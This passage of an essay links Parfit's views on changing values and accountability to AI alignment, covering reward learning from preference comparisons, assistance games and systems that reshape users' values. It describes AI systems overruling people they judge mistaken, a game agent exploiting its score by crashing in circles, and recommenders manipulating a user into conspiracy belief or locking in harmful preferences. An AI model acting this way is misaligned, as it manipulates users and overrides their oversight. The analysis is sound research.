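*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a case that bears on all of these arguments. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document.

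Someone who has received a promise can usually release the person who made it. One exception is a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. He doesn't release her by begging for one later, because addiction clouds his judgement. But nothing clouds the middle-aged husband's judgement. Parfit thinks that if his wife still believes he cannot release her, she must in some sense have made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, who is no longer there.

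This sounds less strange if a person's survival is a matter of degree, as Parfit thinks it is, like a nation's. After the Norman Conquest, England had some of the same people and institutions as before and some new ones. Once we know how much changed, there is nothing more to discover about whether it was still the same nation. The links that matter in a person's life are memories, intentions and character traits, and these links can be strong or weak. When they are weak enough, Parfit thinks we can reasonably speak of an earlier self and a later one.

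He thinks this view makes it more plausible that a person's old promises no longer bind her and that she deserves less punishment for an old crime, though he does not claim that it strictly implies either conclusion. He compares a criminal's later self to a sane accomplice, who deserves punishment in proportion to his part in the crime. If he is right, accountability depends directly on stable values, because someone whose values had changed enough would be accountable for little of what she had done before.

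*Parfit and the Russians* raises a problem for this way of thinking. If one self cannot release the wife from a promise she made to another, then presumably one self cannot commit another either. Yet the young man is trying to commit his older self to giving away land he has not yet inherited. If the older man is someone else, the young man has signed away another person's estate, and if they are the same man, he can release his wife in the usual way. So dividing the husband into two selves doesn't give her a good reason to refuse him. Pettigrew's averages would give the young man's ideals some weight in the older man's decision, but they do not settle what his wife owes to either.

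### Blame

The argument from blame does not require successive selves. It has two premises:

1. We can blame someone for an act only if the act is her own, and not just something that happened through her.
2. An act is her own only if it expresses values that persist.

It follows that we could not blame people who had no persisting values. In an early version of this argument, David Hume argued that actions are "temporary and perishing", so a bad action counts against someone only if it comes from something lasting in her character.

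Modern versions owe a lot to Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 compared two drug addicts. One wishes his craving did not move him, while the other is glad of his. Both take the drug, but only the second fully acts as he wants to, because he endorses the desire that moves him. Philosophers call accounts of this kind "deep-self" theories, because they tie responsibility to what a person endorses or values rather than to whichever desire the person acts on. *Parole and the moral self* (Gomez-Lavin and Prinz, 2019) supports the second premise by arguing that if people behaved at random, a bad deed would reveal nothing about the person who did it, and there would be little reason to hold anyone responsible.

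This argument shows that values must last for some time, but not that they must last very long. Frankfurt's two addicts differ in what they want while they are taking the drug, and the comparison works even if the second addict hated his craving a year ago. Frankfurt later argued that caring about something, unlike wanting it, takes time, since we could not distinguish a person who cared for only a moment from someone acting on impulse. That gives the second premise some support. But a person could care about something for a few months, act on it and then stop caring.

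Suppose that Ruth, at forty, knew how cattle lived and bought beef anyway, and that this was wrong. Buying it was her choice because of what she cared about at forty. Nothing she comes to value at fifty can change that, so the argument does not show that her values had to stay the same afterwards. Dagan and Zimran, who write about sentencing and parole, describe a similar move in criminal law, which has gradually shifted from punishing offenders for a flawed character to censuring their crimes.

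John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza reject the second premise. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that a person is responsible for an act if it came from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons. When a man steals a steak, the process responds to reasons if he could have recognised good reasons to leave it, in a pattern that makes sense to other people, and would have acted on at least some of them. If he would see a $100 fine as a reason not to steal, for example, he should see a $200 fine as a reason too. The process is his own if he has come to see himself as answerable for the acts it produces.

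This theory requires some stability, because a man who recognised reasons at random would not qualify. But two people with opposite values could both meet its conditions, and Ruth could meet them at both forty and fifty. Someone with gaps in her preferences could meet them too, since she can recognise reasons on both sides without knowing how to weigh them. Defenders of deep-self theories can reply that responding to reasons is not enough, because we also want to know what the act reveals about the thief. That may be true of some kinds of blame, such as calling him callous, but even then we need to know only what he was like around the time of the theft.

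### How people connect morality and identity

Parfit's view that a large change of values makes a person less accountable for earlier actions would be more convincing if people ordinarily thought this way. Psychologists have tested part of whether they do by asking people which changes turn someone into a different person.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five studies of Americans. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Depending on the version, he loses nothing, his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated whether he was "still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when he lost nothing, 2.7 when he could not recognise objects, and 3.7 when he lost either his memories or his desires. It passed the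 neutral midpoint of 4 only when he lost his conscience, where it was 4.8.

Later studies in the series asked about a pill that removes a single trait, a soul that moves to another body, and reincarnation. Moral traits mattered most each time. The fifth study, which was closest to ordinary life, asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, when he was 25. They rated how much each of 56 changes would alter his "true self", from 0% to 100%.

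| Kind of change | Average rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 62% | Has become cruel (71%) |
| Personality | 45% | Has become shy (48%) |
| Basic thinking skills | 38% | Has a worse attention span (45%) |
| Memory | 36% | Has become forgetful (47%) |
| Preferences | 31% | Now hates gardening (19%) |
| Perception | 30% | Has become colour-blind (24%) |

Every moral change on the list scored higher than every other change. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, replicated the work. A utility function covers preferences about gardening as well as cruelty, so these results suggest that most of what it contains could change without making a person seem like someone else. But the studies measured judgements about identity, and a participant could think that a friend's true self had changed and still think the friend had to repay an old debt.

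The direction of the change may also matter. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) starts with the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his head in 1848 and reportedly became so much crueller that friends said he was "no longer Gage". Tobia told half of 140 participants that a kind Phineas became cruel, and the other half that a cruel Phineas became kind. Participants rated whether he was still the same man, from 1 (still the same person) to 7 (the original man had died and a different person existed). The average was 3.26 when he got worse and 2.61 when he got better.

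Another 140 people read about Parfit's Russian. Some read the original version, and others read a reversed one in which a young man opposed to socialism wanted to keep the land and later wished to give it away. The average rating was 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed version. In both experiments the difference was modest, at 0.36 and 0.40 standard deviations, and every average was on the "same person" side of the scale.

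The Russian experiment is hard to interpret. To answer that the older man was the same person, participants also had to say that he could release his wife from her promise, so no answer suited those who thought he was the same man but that she should still refuse. In both versions, the young man also called his possible later self "corrupted", a word that was not in Parfit's 1973 telling.

Lee and Feldman repeated an earlier experiment with 803 Americans and again found that people think a moral improvement reflects someone's true self more than a moral decline does. According to Peer Community In, a peer-review service, the original experiment also found that people see in others' true selves whatever they themselves consider morally or politically good. A socialist and a landowner might therefore disagree about whether the nobleman had lost his true self because they disagreed about land.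 The question would then be a poor way to decide whether his wife must keep her promise. But the evidence is mixed. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz cite 2016 experiments in which people saw a loss of identity whether someone's values got better or worse.

Gomez-Lavin and Prinz also tested whether a change of values affects punishment. In pilot tests, participants who agreed that an offender had become a different person still wanted to punish him, even for cheating on his taxes. The researchers therefore took a less direct approach and asked 120 people about parole for James Wilson, who had served eight years of a ten-year sentence for vehicular manslaughter. In one version his moral values had changed, while in the other he had kept them but decided to avoid crime because of the consequences. On a scale where 7 meant he definitely deserved to be released, the average rating was 5.73 when his values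 had changed and 4.97 when they had not.

In a second experiment with 181 people, participants found a parole board's refusal harder to defend if Wilson's values had changed. Both experiments suggest that people treat a moral change as a reason for leniency. They are weaker evidence that it reduces blame for the original crime, because participants also thought the man with new values was less likely to feel an urge to reoffend. In a statistical analysis, judgements about identity explained part of the effect on parole, but participants made all these judgements at about the same time, so it is hard to know which influenced which. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz acknowledge that someone might think Wilson deserves less further punishment but is still fully responsible for what he did.

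People's beliefs about what an act reveals about the offender seem to affect the punishment they want. Maffly-Kipp, Rivera and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of True Self-Attributions on the Endorsement of Retributive and Restorative Justice*, found in samples of 521 and 404 people that those who attributed a crime to the offender's true self were more likely to favour retribution. This fits deep-self theories as a description of how people blame, but it does not show that they are right to blame this way.

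### Trust

Someone who relies on a promise cares more about what the other person will value later than about what they value now. Suppose Nora agrees to share a flat with her sister for three years. Her sister can trust her only if she can expect Nora to keep her word, and Nora will keep it only if her values during those years support doing so. So trust seems to require stable values.

But Nora's sister needs very few of Nora's values to last. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt describes promises as "islands of security" in an uncertain future. Promises are useful because people cannot be sure today who they will be tomorrow. If Nora loses interest in living with her sister, she may still stay because she said she would. For the promise to work, she has to go on caring about keeping promises, but her other values can change a good deal.

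A person's values cannot change without limit if others are to trust her, because she has to care about keeping her promises enough to outweigh whatever tempts her to break them. Suppose she has borrowed $500 from her sister and would find breaking her word as bad as losing $2,000. If she came to care two or three times as much about money, and no less about her word, she would still repay the loan. She would default only if she came to care more than four times as much about money. Trust therefore requires her to keep ranking certain options the same way, which she could do with many different utility functions.

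The stability has to last as long as the promise does. If people's commitment to keeping their word changes as slowly as most opinions in the panel surveys, a three-year lease would be fairly safe and a lifelong vow much less so.

People also need to trust themselves. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argues that people make plans because they cannot work everything out again at each moment and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Nora cannot rank law against music. If she reopened the question every morning, she would never finish a law degree or learn a concerto. Once she has decided on law, she has a reason not to reconsider unless something important changes, so her plan stays stable even though she still cannot rank the two.

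This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that accountability requires a complete ranking. Nora's sister and her employer can rely on her commitments without knowing how she would rank every other life she might have led. Strohminger (2018), in *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, suggests that people judge identity mainly to keep track of moral agents. If she is right, it makes sense that we care much more when a friend becomes dishonest than when he loses interest in gardening.

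The nobleman did not trust his own values to last, so he relied on a legal document and on his wife. His plan could work even if he changed completely, as long as she kept her promise. His reliance on her gives her a better reason to refuse him than the thought that her husband no longer exists. He wanted the promise only in case he changed his mind, so it would have been useless if he could then release her from it. On this view there is one husband, who deliberately gave up his power to release her. Parfit thinks most people would deny that anyone of sound mind can do that. If they are right, his reliance on her explains why she should hesitate, but it does not show that she must refuse.

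### Integrity

A person can keep all her promises and still have no convictions. In 1973, Bernard Williams illustrated integrity with the example of George, a chemist who needs work but strongly opposes chemical and biological weapons. Someone offers him a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and probably get more done. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would apparently tell George to accept. Williams objects that this treats George's deepest commitments as one consideration among many, to be set aside whenever others outweigh them, although his actions should flow from those commitments.

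One argument for stable values is that a person stands for something only if she is willing to make sacrifices for it. Someone who revises her values whenever they call for a sacrifice never makes one, because she gives up the value first. She therefore stands for nothing, even if she acts every day on the values she holds at the time.

This is a good argument against one kind of change, but it does not apply to Ruth, who gave up a meal she enjoyed, and perhaps faced family arguments, because of her new view of animals. The nobleman looks worse, since he abandoned his belief in sharing land at around the time he would have had to share his own. But the timing doesn't prove that he changed his mind to keep his land. Suppose he had spent ten years helping peasants run farms and had watched the farms fail. He might then have changed his mind even if he had stood to inherit nothing. To judge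 his integrity, we need to know whether he would have kept his ideals if they hadn't required him to share his land.

Cheshire Calhoun's *Standing for Something* (1995) treats integrity as a social virtue and questions whether it is mainly loyalty to one's own projects. In her view, people are trying to work out together how to live, and each owes the others her best judgement, without hiding it to please them or avoid trouble. But someone who offers her judgement in this spirit also has to take objections seriously, so a fanatic who has held the same view for fifty years and never listened to anyone may have less integrity than a person who changed her mind in an argument.

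Calhoun also denies that a person must resolve all her inner conflicts to have integrity. When Ruth was forty and could not decide between tradition and animal welfare, admitting this would have shown more integrity than claiming a firm opinion to impress her sister. Integrity therefore requires her to keep a value even when doing so becomes difficult or unpopular, unless someone gives her a good reason to drop it. It does not require her to have a settled view on everything or to keep the same view for life.

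### The excuse that one's values have changed

Suppose a man borrows money in March and refuses to repay it in June because he no longer believes in repaying debts. He may be sincere, but if a change of values excused him, anyone could escape any obligation by claiming one, and other people could rarely check whether the claim was true.

We can hold people accountable for what they do without requiring their values to stay the same, provided we don't accept a change of values as an excuse. A borrower who changes his mind about debts still owes the money. Institutions already work this way, since a court does not ask whether he still approves of his contract. Auditing an AI system against a written standard could serve a similar purpose.

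People can also ask someone to justify a change in their values. The nobleman's wife can ask him what he learned, when he learned it, and whether he would accept the same explanation from a man who owed him land. He doesn't answer any of these questions by saying "I have changed", but he gives her a reason to consider if he says that the peasants on the next estate lost everything to moneylenders within a year.

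It is less clear which values he should use to justify the change. If he may appeal to his new values, he can justify almost any change, but if he may appeal only to his old ones, he can justify filling a gap in them but not reversing a ranking he was sure about. Allowing only the old values would be too strict, because a slave trader who became an abolitionist might be unable to justify his change. Using standards he shares with the people he answers to is more promising. He and his wife may disagree about property but both still think that peasants should not starve and that a person should not lie about his reasons. As long as some shared standards last from the act until he answers for it, she can hold him to account, even if much else about him has changed. If they had no standards in common, he could tell her his reasons but she would have no way to assess them.

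Talk of change can even make people more willing to answer for what they did. Helgason and Berman's *Reflecting on Identity-Change Facilitates Confession of Past Misdeeds* (2022) found, in four studies with 3,351 participants, that people who reflected on how they had changed confessed more to past misdeeds and justified them less. They could admit to an act without fearing that it would count against their present character. But confessing is only part of accountability, and someone who says "that's not who I am anymore" may admit everything and still refuse to make up for the damage.

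Some practices of accountability make little sense unless values can change. We ask wrongdoers to apologise and reform, and nobody could do so sincerely if she had to keep the values that led to the wrong. Arendt makes a related point that people need promises to be able to rely on the future, and forgiveness so that the consequences of a single act do not trap them for life. Fazeli (2026) argues in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness* that a wrongdoer's blameworthiness can diminish and even end during her lifetime, but he ties this to the harm she receives, so a change of values alone might not be enough.

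Reform also limits how far a person can disown her past. If her earlier self were someone else, she would have nothing to apologise for, and her victims would have nobody to forgive. To apologise, she must accept that she did wrong and reject the values that led her to do it. Her new values also have to last. A thief who is honest for a week has not reformed, and a parole board that released Wilson because his values had changed would be relying on them not to change back.

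## Learning human values as one fixed reward function

AI developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer, rather than what they value and why. They use many thousands of these replies to build a reward function, a numerical score that an AI system learns to maximise. The score ranks every pair of answers and stays the same until someone retrains it, so this method assumes that human values are complete and stable.

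This approach is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) surveys papers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human values. It reports that 82% of them treat preferences as a stand-in for values. Of the papers that used human raters, 77% did not state how many raters they used.

### From comparisons to a score

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a loop with three steps. People compare pairs of things the system has done, such as two answers to the same question. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores each answer. They then train the system to produce answers with high scores, and the loop repeats with its new answers. Some newer methods train the system directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

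Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 2.2, for example, gives a 90% chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer. Developers fit the model by finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

The model treats inconsistent choices as noise. In the model, people make more mistakes when two answers have similar scores, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the scores are. If people never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order of the answers. A more general version, called Boltzmann rationality, multiplies all the scores by a number β, which is zero for someone who chooses at random and grows without limit as mistakes become rarer.

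But raters' judgements have problems beyond occasional mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters work under instructions and time pressure, that reasonable raters disagree, and that some reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a comparison does not determine how much the rater valued caution or concision, so the model has to infer a single score from many judgements made for different reasons.

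### Scoring careers that people cannot rank

Suppose many people in Nora's position choose between careers. They choose law over music 50% of the time, and a law job with a slightly higher salary over the original law job 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the original law job and music equal scores and scores the better-paid law job 2.2 higher, so it predicts that 90% will choose the better-paid law job over music. But if people have no settled preference between law and music, a small raise might not create one, and they may still split evenly between the better-paid law job and music.

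Asking people about the third pair does not solve the problem. Suppose they do split evenly between improved law and music, and we collect the same number of choices for each pair. If we set law's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.58 for music and 1.15 for improved law.

| Comparison | What people choose | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Improved law over law | 90% | 76% |
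| Music over law | 50% | 64% |
| Improved law over music | 50% | 64% |

The model is now wrong about all three pairs. It implies that people prefer music to law, although they chose each equally often. A million more choices in the same proportions would not change the scores, but would make us more confident in them.

We would see the same choices if half the people firmly preferred law and the other half firmly preferred music. The bad fit therefore shows that no single ranking explains the choices, but we can't tell from it whether individuals have gaps in their preferences or disagree with one another. Asking each person the same question several times would help distinguish these cases, because people with firm preferences would rarely switch answers.

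### How forced choices look to an assistant

Someone who has to choose between options she cannot rank needs some way of doing it. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she has two utility functions and gives them slightly different weights each time she chooses. They prove that when the weights vary only a little,

P(A over B) ≈ Φ(d / (τ · |d₁ − d₂|)).

Here d₁ and d₂ are A's leads over B on the two functions, d is the average of those leads at her usual weights, and τ measures how much the weights vary. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and large positive numbers into nearly 100%.

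Nora's two functions score security and artistic satisfaction. Law leads music by 4 on security and trails by 4 on artistic satisfaction, so with equal usual weights d is 0 and she chooses law half the time. Improved law leads music by 4.5 on security and trails by 3.5 on artistic satisfaction, so d is 0.5. If τ is 0.2, she chooses improved law over music 62% of the time. She always chooses improved law over the original because it is better on both functions, whatever the weights.

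An observer who assumes that Nora has one utility function will conclude that she makes many mistakes, although she has made none by her own standards. Benavoli and colleagues say that a fully rational person will appear "bounded-rational", like someone who errs because of limited time or ability.

This can lead an AI system to ignore her. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the assistance game, in which an assistant tries to maximise a person's utility function without knowing what it is. The assistant can act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can let it go ahead or switch it off. Suppose it could enrol Nora in a law course that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her, while doing nothing is worth 0. Enrolling her is worth 0 on average. Deferring to her is worth 5 if she always decides correctly and 3 if she errs a fifth of the time, so the assistant should defer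 in either case. But if it were certain that the course was worth 10, deferring to her with the same error rate would be worth only 8, so it would enrol her without asking.

If Nora switches between law and music because her values are unsettled, the assistant has mistaken this for error and used it as a reason to overrule her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant that is certain of a person's utility function never does best by deferring to that person if they appear boundedly rational. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that relied on a single best guess at the utility function never deferred.

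They conclude that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start" because it forces people to choose. That conclusion is stronger than their proof supports. The proof describes one way of making forced choices, although they argue that others have a similar effect, and an assistant with no uncertainty is an extreme case. Nora's reversals would also cluster on pairs that involve a trade-off, so a researcher who repeated questions could notice that the reversals weren't ordinary carelessness.

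Letting people say that they cannot compare two options removes the problem for someone who is otherwise rational, because deferring to her is then never worse than the alternatives. But Benavoli and colleagues find that an assistant with no uncertainty would still overrule someone who also makes real mistakes. The assistant therefore needs both a way to represent options that a person cannot compare and some uncertainty about its own estimates.

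### Telling values from mistakes

Even an assistant that observed everything Nora did could not be sure which of her choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

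Suppose Ruth orders bean stew whenever it is on the menu. She may like stew best and order what she likes, like beef best and always order the opposite of what she wants, or have no preference and order stew by reflex. All three explanations predict the same orders, so watching more meals would not show which is right. An assistant that settled on the second explanation would bring her beef. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule for turning a reward function into actions) would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

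More surprisingly, the usual scientific preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the second and third, even though they seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. If we already have a program that reproduces Ruth's behaviour, a few more lines turn it into the explanation that she does all this by reflex. Reversing both her rewards and the way she pursues them also takes very little code. A realistic explanation has to be longer, because it must specify each of her biases and its strength, such as how much an irrelevant number would change her offer for a bottle of wine.

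They argue for that last step informally and present it as a conjecture. One objection is that similar reasoning would cause trouble for physics, where scientists have a single history to explain and rely on simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions. But a physicist who separated the two oddly would still predict that history correctly. An assistant that got Ruth's rewards backwards would also predict her orders perfectly, but it would then work against her.

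The problem also arises with plausible explanations. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker with a hand that he is unlikely to beat. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has the better cards. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. We could learn more by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still rely on assumptions about how people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as rational. People must share many of them, since we often agree when someone is making a mistake.

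Much of the later work supplies such assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and memory. This would count against the idea that Ruth always does the opposite of what she wants, and give more weight to choices she thought about longer. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people's values have a rational structure, so an AI system could work out many of them from a few. For example, if someone wants to stay healthy and thinks a flu vaccine would help, she probably values being vaccinated. Both ideas are reasonable, but they assume that people are fairly good at pursuing what they want, which behaviour alone cannot establish. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) claims that researchers can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, but it too relies on a model of how people choose.

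Researchers can also change a person's situation instead of just watching her. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves, for one simple model, that passive observation cannot show whether a person's actions reflect her surroundings or a distortion in how she takes in evidence. In a related model, well-chosen interventions can separate the two. The method is promising, but the evidence comes from simulations. It still needs testing on real people, who may also change their goals or act strategically.

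### Defending a single function

Developers can defend a reward function as a compact approximation without believing that people have one in their heads. Comparing every pair among 1,000 answers takes 499,500 comparisons, whereas a reward model needs only 1,000 scores and can also score answers that nobody has compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise reward functions, agree that any replacement should be similarly compact.

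A single reward function approximates some preferences better than others. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could rank nearly all the simple gambles, so scoring those options on one scale would lose little. It would probably work less well for careers or moral dilemmas. A reward function can also leave out things people care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a standard reward function scores each moment and adds up the scores, so it cannot reward keeping a promise unless its description of the moment includes the promise.

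Training can also give a small error in the score large effects, because the system looks for whatever scores highest. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a boat-racing game in which an AI system scored highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. People wrote that score by hand, but a system could exploit errors in a learned score in the same way.

Another defence is that the assistant can stay uncertain about the function, as in the assistance game. This is an improvement, because an uncertain assistant has a reason to ask before it acts. But if it considers only single functions, it treats a gap in a person's preferences as a preference it has not learned yet. It may ask Nora whether she prefers law, get an answer she could as easily have reversed, and record it as evidence of a ranking. With enough answers, it could become more certain even though none of the functions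 it considered was correct.

Some researchers would aim for what people would want after reflection. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which a powerful AI system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had become more like the people they wish to be. This would correct for ignorance and carelessness, which affect people's answers in forced choices as well as their values do.

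But reflection need not lead to a single function. Ruth could have settled on the stew or the roast, depending on whether she spent more time with her sister or her grandmother, and she might have approved of either result. Yudkowsky answers that the system should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. That is sensible, but it leaves the system without a target where those wishes differ. We would also need to decide which changes count as improvements in someone's thinking, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that we cannot do so by observing behaviour.

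Armstrong has proposed a different way to build a utility function, using a person's partial and conflicting preferences. The method would collect the comparisons she makes when imagining particular situations, weight them, and use her preferences about her own preferences to resolve conflicts. In *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Armstrong (2018) describes human values as "contradictory, underdefined, changeable, and manipulable", so he does not think people already have such a function.

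His proposal makes it more explicit than ordinary reward learning does how much construction is involved. But suppose Ruth has no view about how much weight tradition deserves, or about which view she would like to have. The method then needs a default, and whoever picks it decides what she has for lunch. Her views about her own values may not be firm either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their values differently when the questions come in a different order.

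### Scores that allow gaps

When people's answers do not fit the model, developers can try to change the answers or the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in changing the answers, including by training people to compare behaviour in a simple grid world the way a given model assumes they do. One common model assumes that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour earns more total reward. Reward functions learned with this model often did not lead to near-optimal performance, even when the data came from people who had received training.

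*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes a method that lets people prefer either of two options, call them equivalent, or call them incomparable. The system then learns several scores for each option instead of one. With separate scores for security and artistic satisfaction, it could represent Nora's preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model could not fit.

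Benavoli and colleagues tried a similar approach on a simulated person with two hidden utility functions. When she faced a trade-off, she could keep both options instead of picking one. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the method recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that would not affect her choices. This shows that a system can learn gaps from a modest amount of data when its assumptions are correct. Learning from real people is harder because raters might say "incomparable" to avoid thinking. They would need a reason to answer honestly, as Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had.

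Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list other approaches, including giving each option a range of utilities. Ranges do not suit Nora's case very well. Law would range from 3 to 8 and improved law from 3.5 to 8.5. If the system ranked one option higher only when its whole range was above the other's, it would leave the two law jobs unranked, although she clearly prefers the better-paid one. Keeping the two scores separate avoids this mistake.

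They propose modelling decisions in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. A person first judges the options by each of her values separately. She then weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can, in a way that may depend on the context and may leave some options unranked. Finally, she chooses given whatever ranking she has.

In the three-stage model, Ruth at forty evaluates the stew and the roast separately for animal welfare and for tradition. She tries to commensurate these judgements but cannot rank the two meals, and then decides on the roast out of habit. A reward model trained only on her lunch choices would represent her as preferring the roast. The three-stage model can represent her as choosing it without preferring it, and it also records which values conflicted.

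The evaluation stage can be complicated because a system cannot observe an act's helpfulness directly, as it might observe a price. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that large language models may have learned roughly how people use concepts like helpfulness, and that researchers could build this knowledge into a more structured model of human decisions.

They present the model as a direction for research, and its extra detail makes it harder to infer from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that two hidden parts of a person cannot be told apart from behaviour alone, and this model has three. If Ruth starts serving stew, she may have changed her mind about what cattle experience, given more weight to animals, or just broken a habit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little about a person's values, so a system that used their model would probably also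 need to learn from the reasons people give.

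## Modelling human values that change under an AI system's influence

An AI system that learns a person's values can also change them. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day, or watches whatever a recommender system plays next, may come to want different things as a result. A developer who trains such a system on a fixed reward function has to choose which version of the person's values it should satisfy, and may do so without noticing.

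### A decision process with changing rewards

Engineers often describe an AI system's situation as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system acts, the next state depends on both, and a reward function scores each step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person to this picture. Their dynamic-reward process has five parts:

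- the possible states of the world, s
- the possible "cognitive states" of the person, θ, which cover whatever affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and moods
- the actions open to the system, a
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next pair of states
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which scores a step as the person would if she were in that state.

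The system's action can therefore change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so a person in one state can evaluate what happens to her in another. For example, Ruth at forty can judge the dinners she will eat at fifty.

A person's reward function can change without their values changing. Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs and passing moods because current methods for learning rewards cannot separate these from preferences. Both of Ruth's original histories, the one in which she learned how cattle live and the one in which she came to care, would therefore count as reward changes.

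Influence has an equally broad meaning. A policy influences someone if it changes how her cognitive states are likely to develop, compared with the system doing nothing. Both telling Ruth a fact about cattle and lying to her could be influence in this sense.

### Satisfaction at each moment

The main example concerns Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state. These are his scores.

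| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. Doing nothing for H steps yields 10H. Showing him the content every time loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing yields more, 20 against 0. Over three, showing him the content yields more, 100 against 30, and over ten it yields 800 against 100. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he hates the idea at the start.

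Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning optimise something close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The match is approximate because clicks are a poor measure of satisfaction.

A defender of the objective could say that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off, and that if he isn't, his first score should have been lower. But lowering it only delays the result. If the penalty for the first exposure were 10,000 instead of 100, influencing Bob would still score higher over 113 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. In these cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if the person's long-run average satisfaction would be higher after it than it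 could ever be without it.

Ordinary Bob could make his objection grow with the number of steps, so that it always outweighed the later gains. The conspiracy theorist could then respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. The defence also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. Pettigrew faced the same problem of comparison when he tried to average a person's utilities over time.

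A system that plans only one step ahead would leave ordinary Bob alone, since 10 is more than −100. But short planning doesn't always help. Clickbait wins attention at first but later makes users distrust the site, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon rules out slow kinds of manipulation and makes others less worthwhile, but it also makes the system ignore later harms.

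### Holding people to their first values

A system could learn Bob's values once, at the start, and score everything by them. This works if he starts in his ordinary state, because the system then does nothing. But if the developers learned his reward function while he was a conspiracy theorist, each exposure would score 100 for ever. If Bob somehow recovered, the system would draw him back in, even though he would now score that step at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging them after he would have begun to question them.

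Regular retraining may not end this lock-in. If the developers ask Bob again next year, he will say that he wants more of the same, because the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist.

Scoring by initial values can also push people away from those values. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but he would hate living as a poet. By his initial values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score each step of his new life at −10. Even if Derek had always known that poetry would make him miserable and wanted it anyway, that would be a reason to let him try, but hardly to keep him at it after he had changed his mind.

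### Eight objectives

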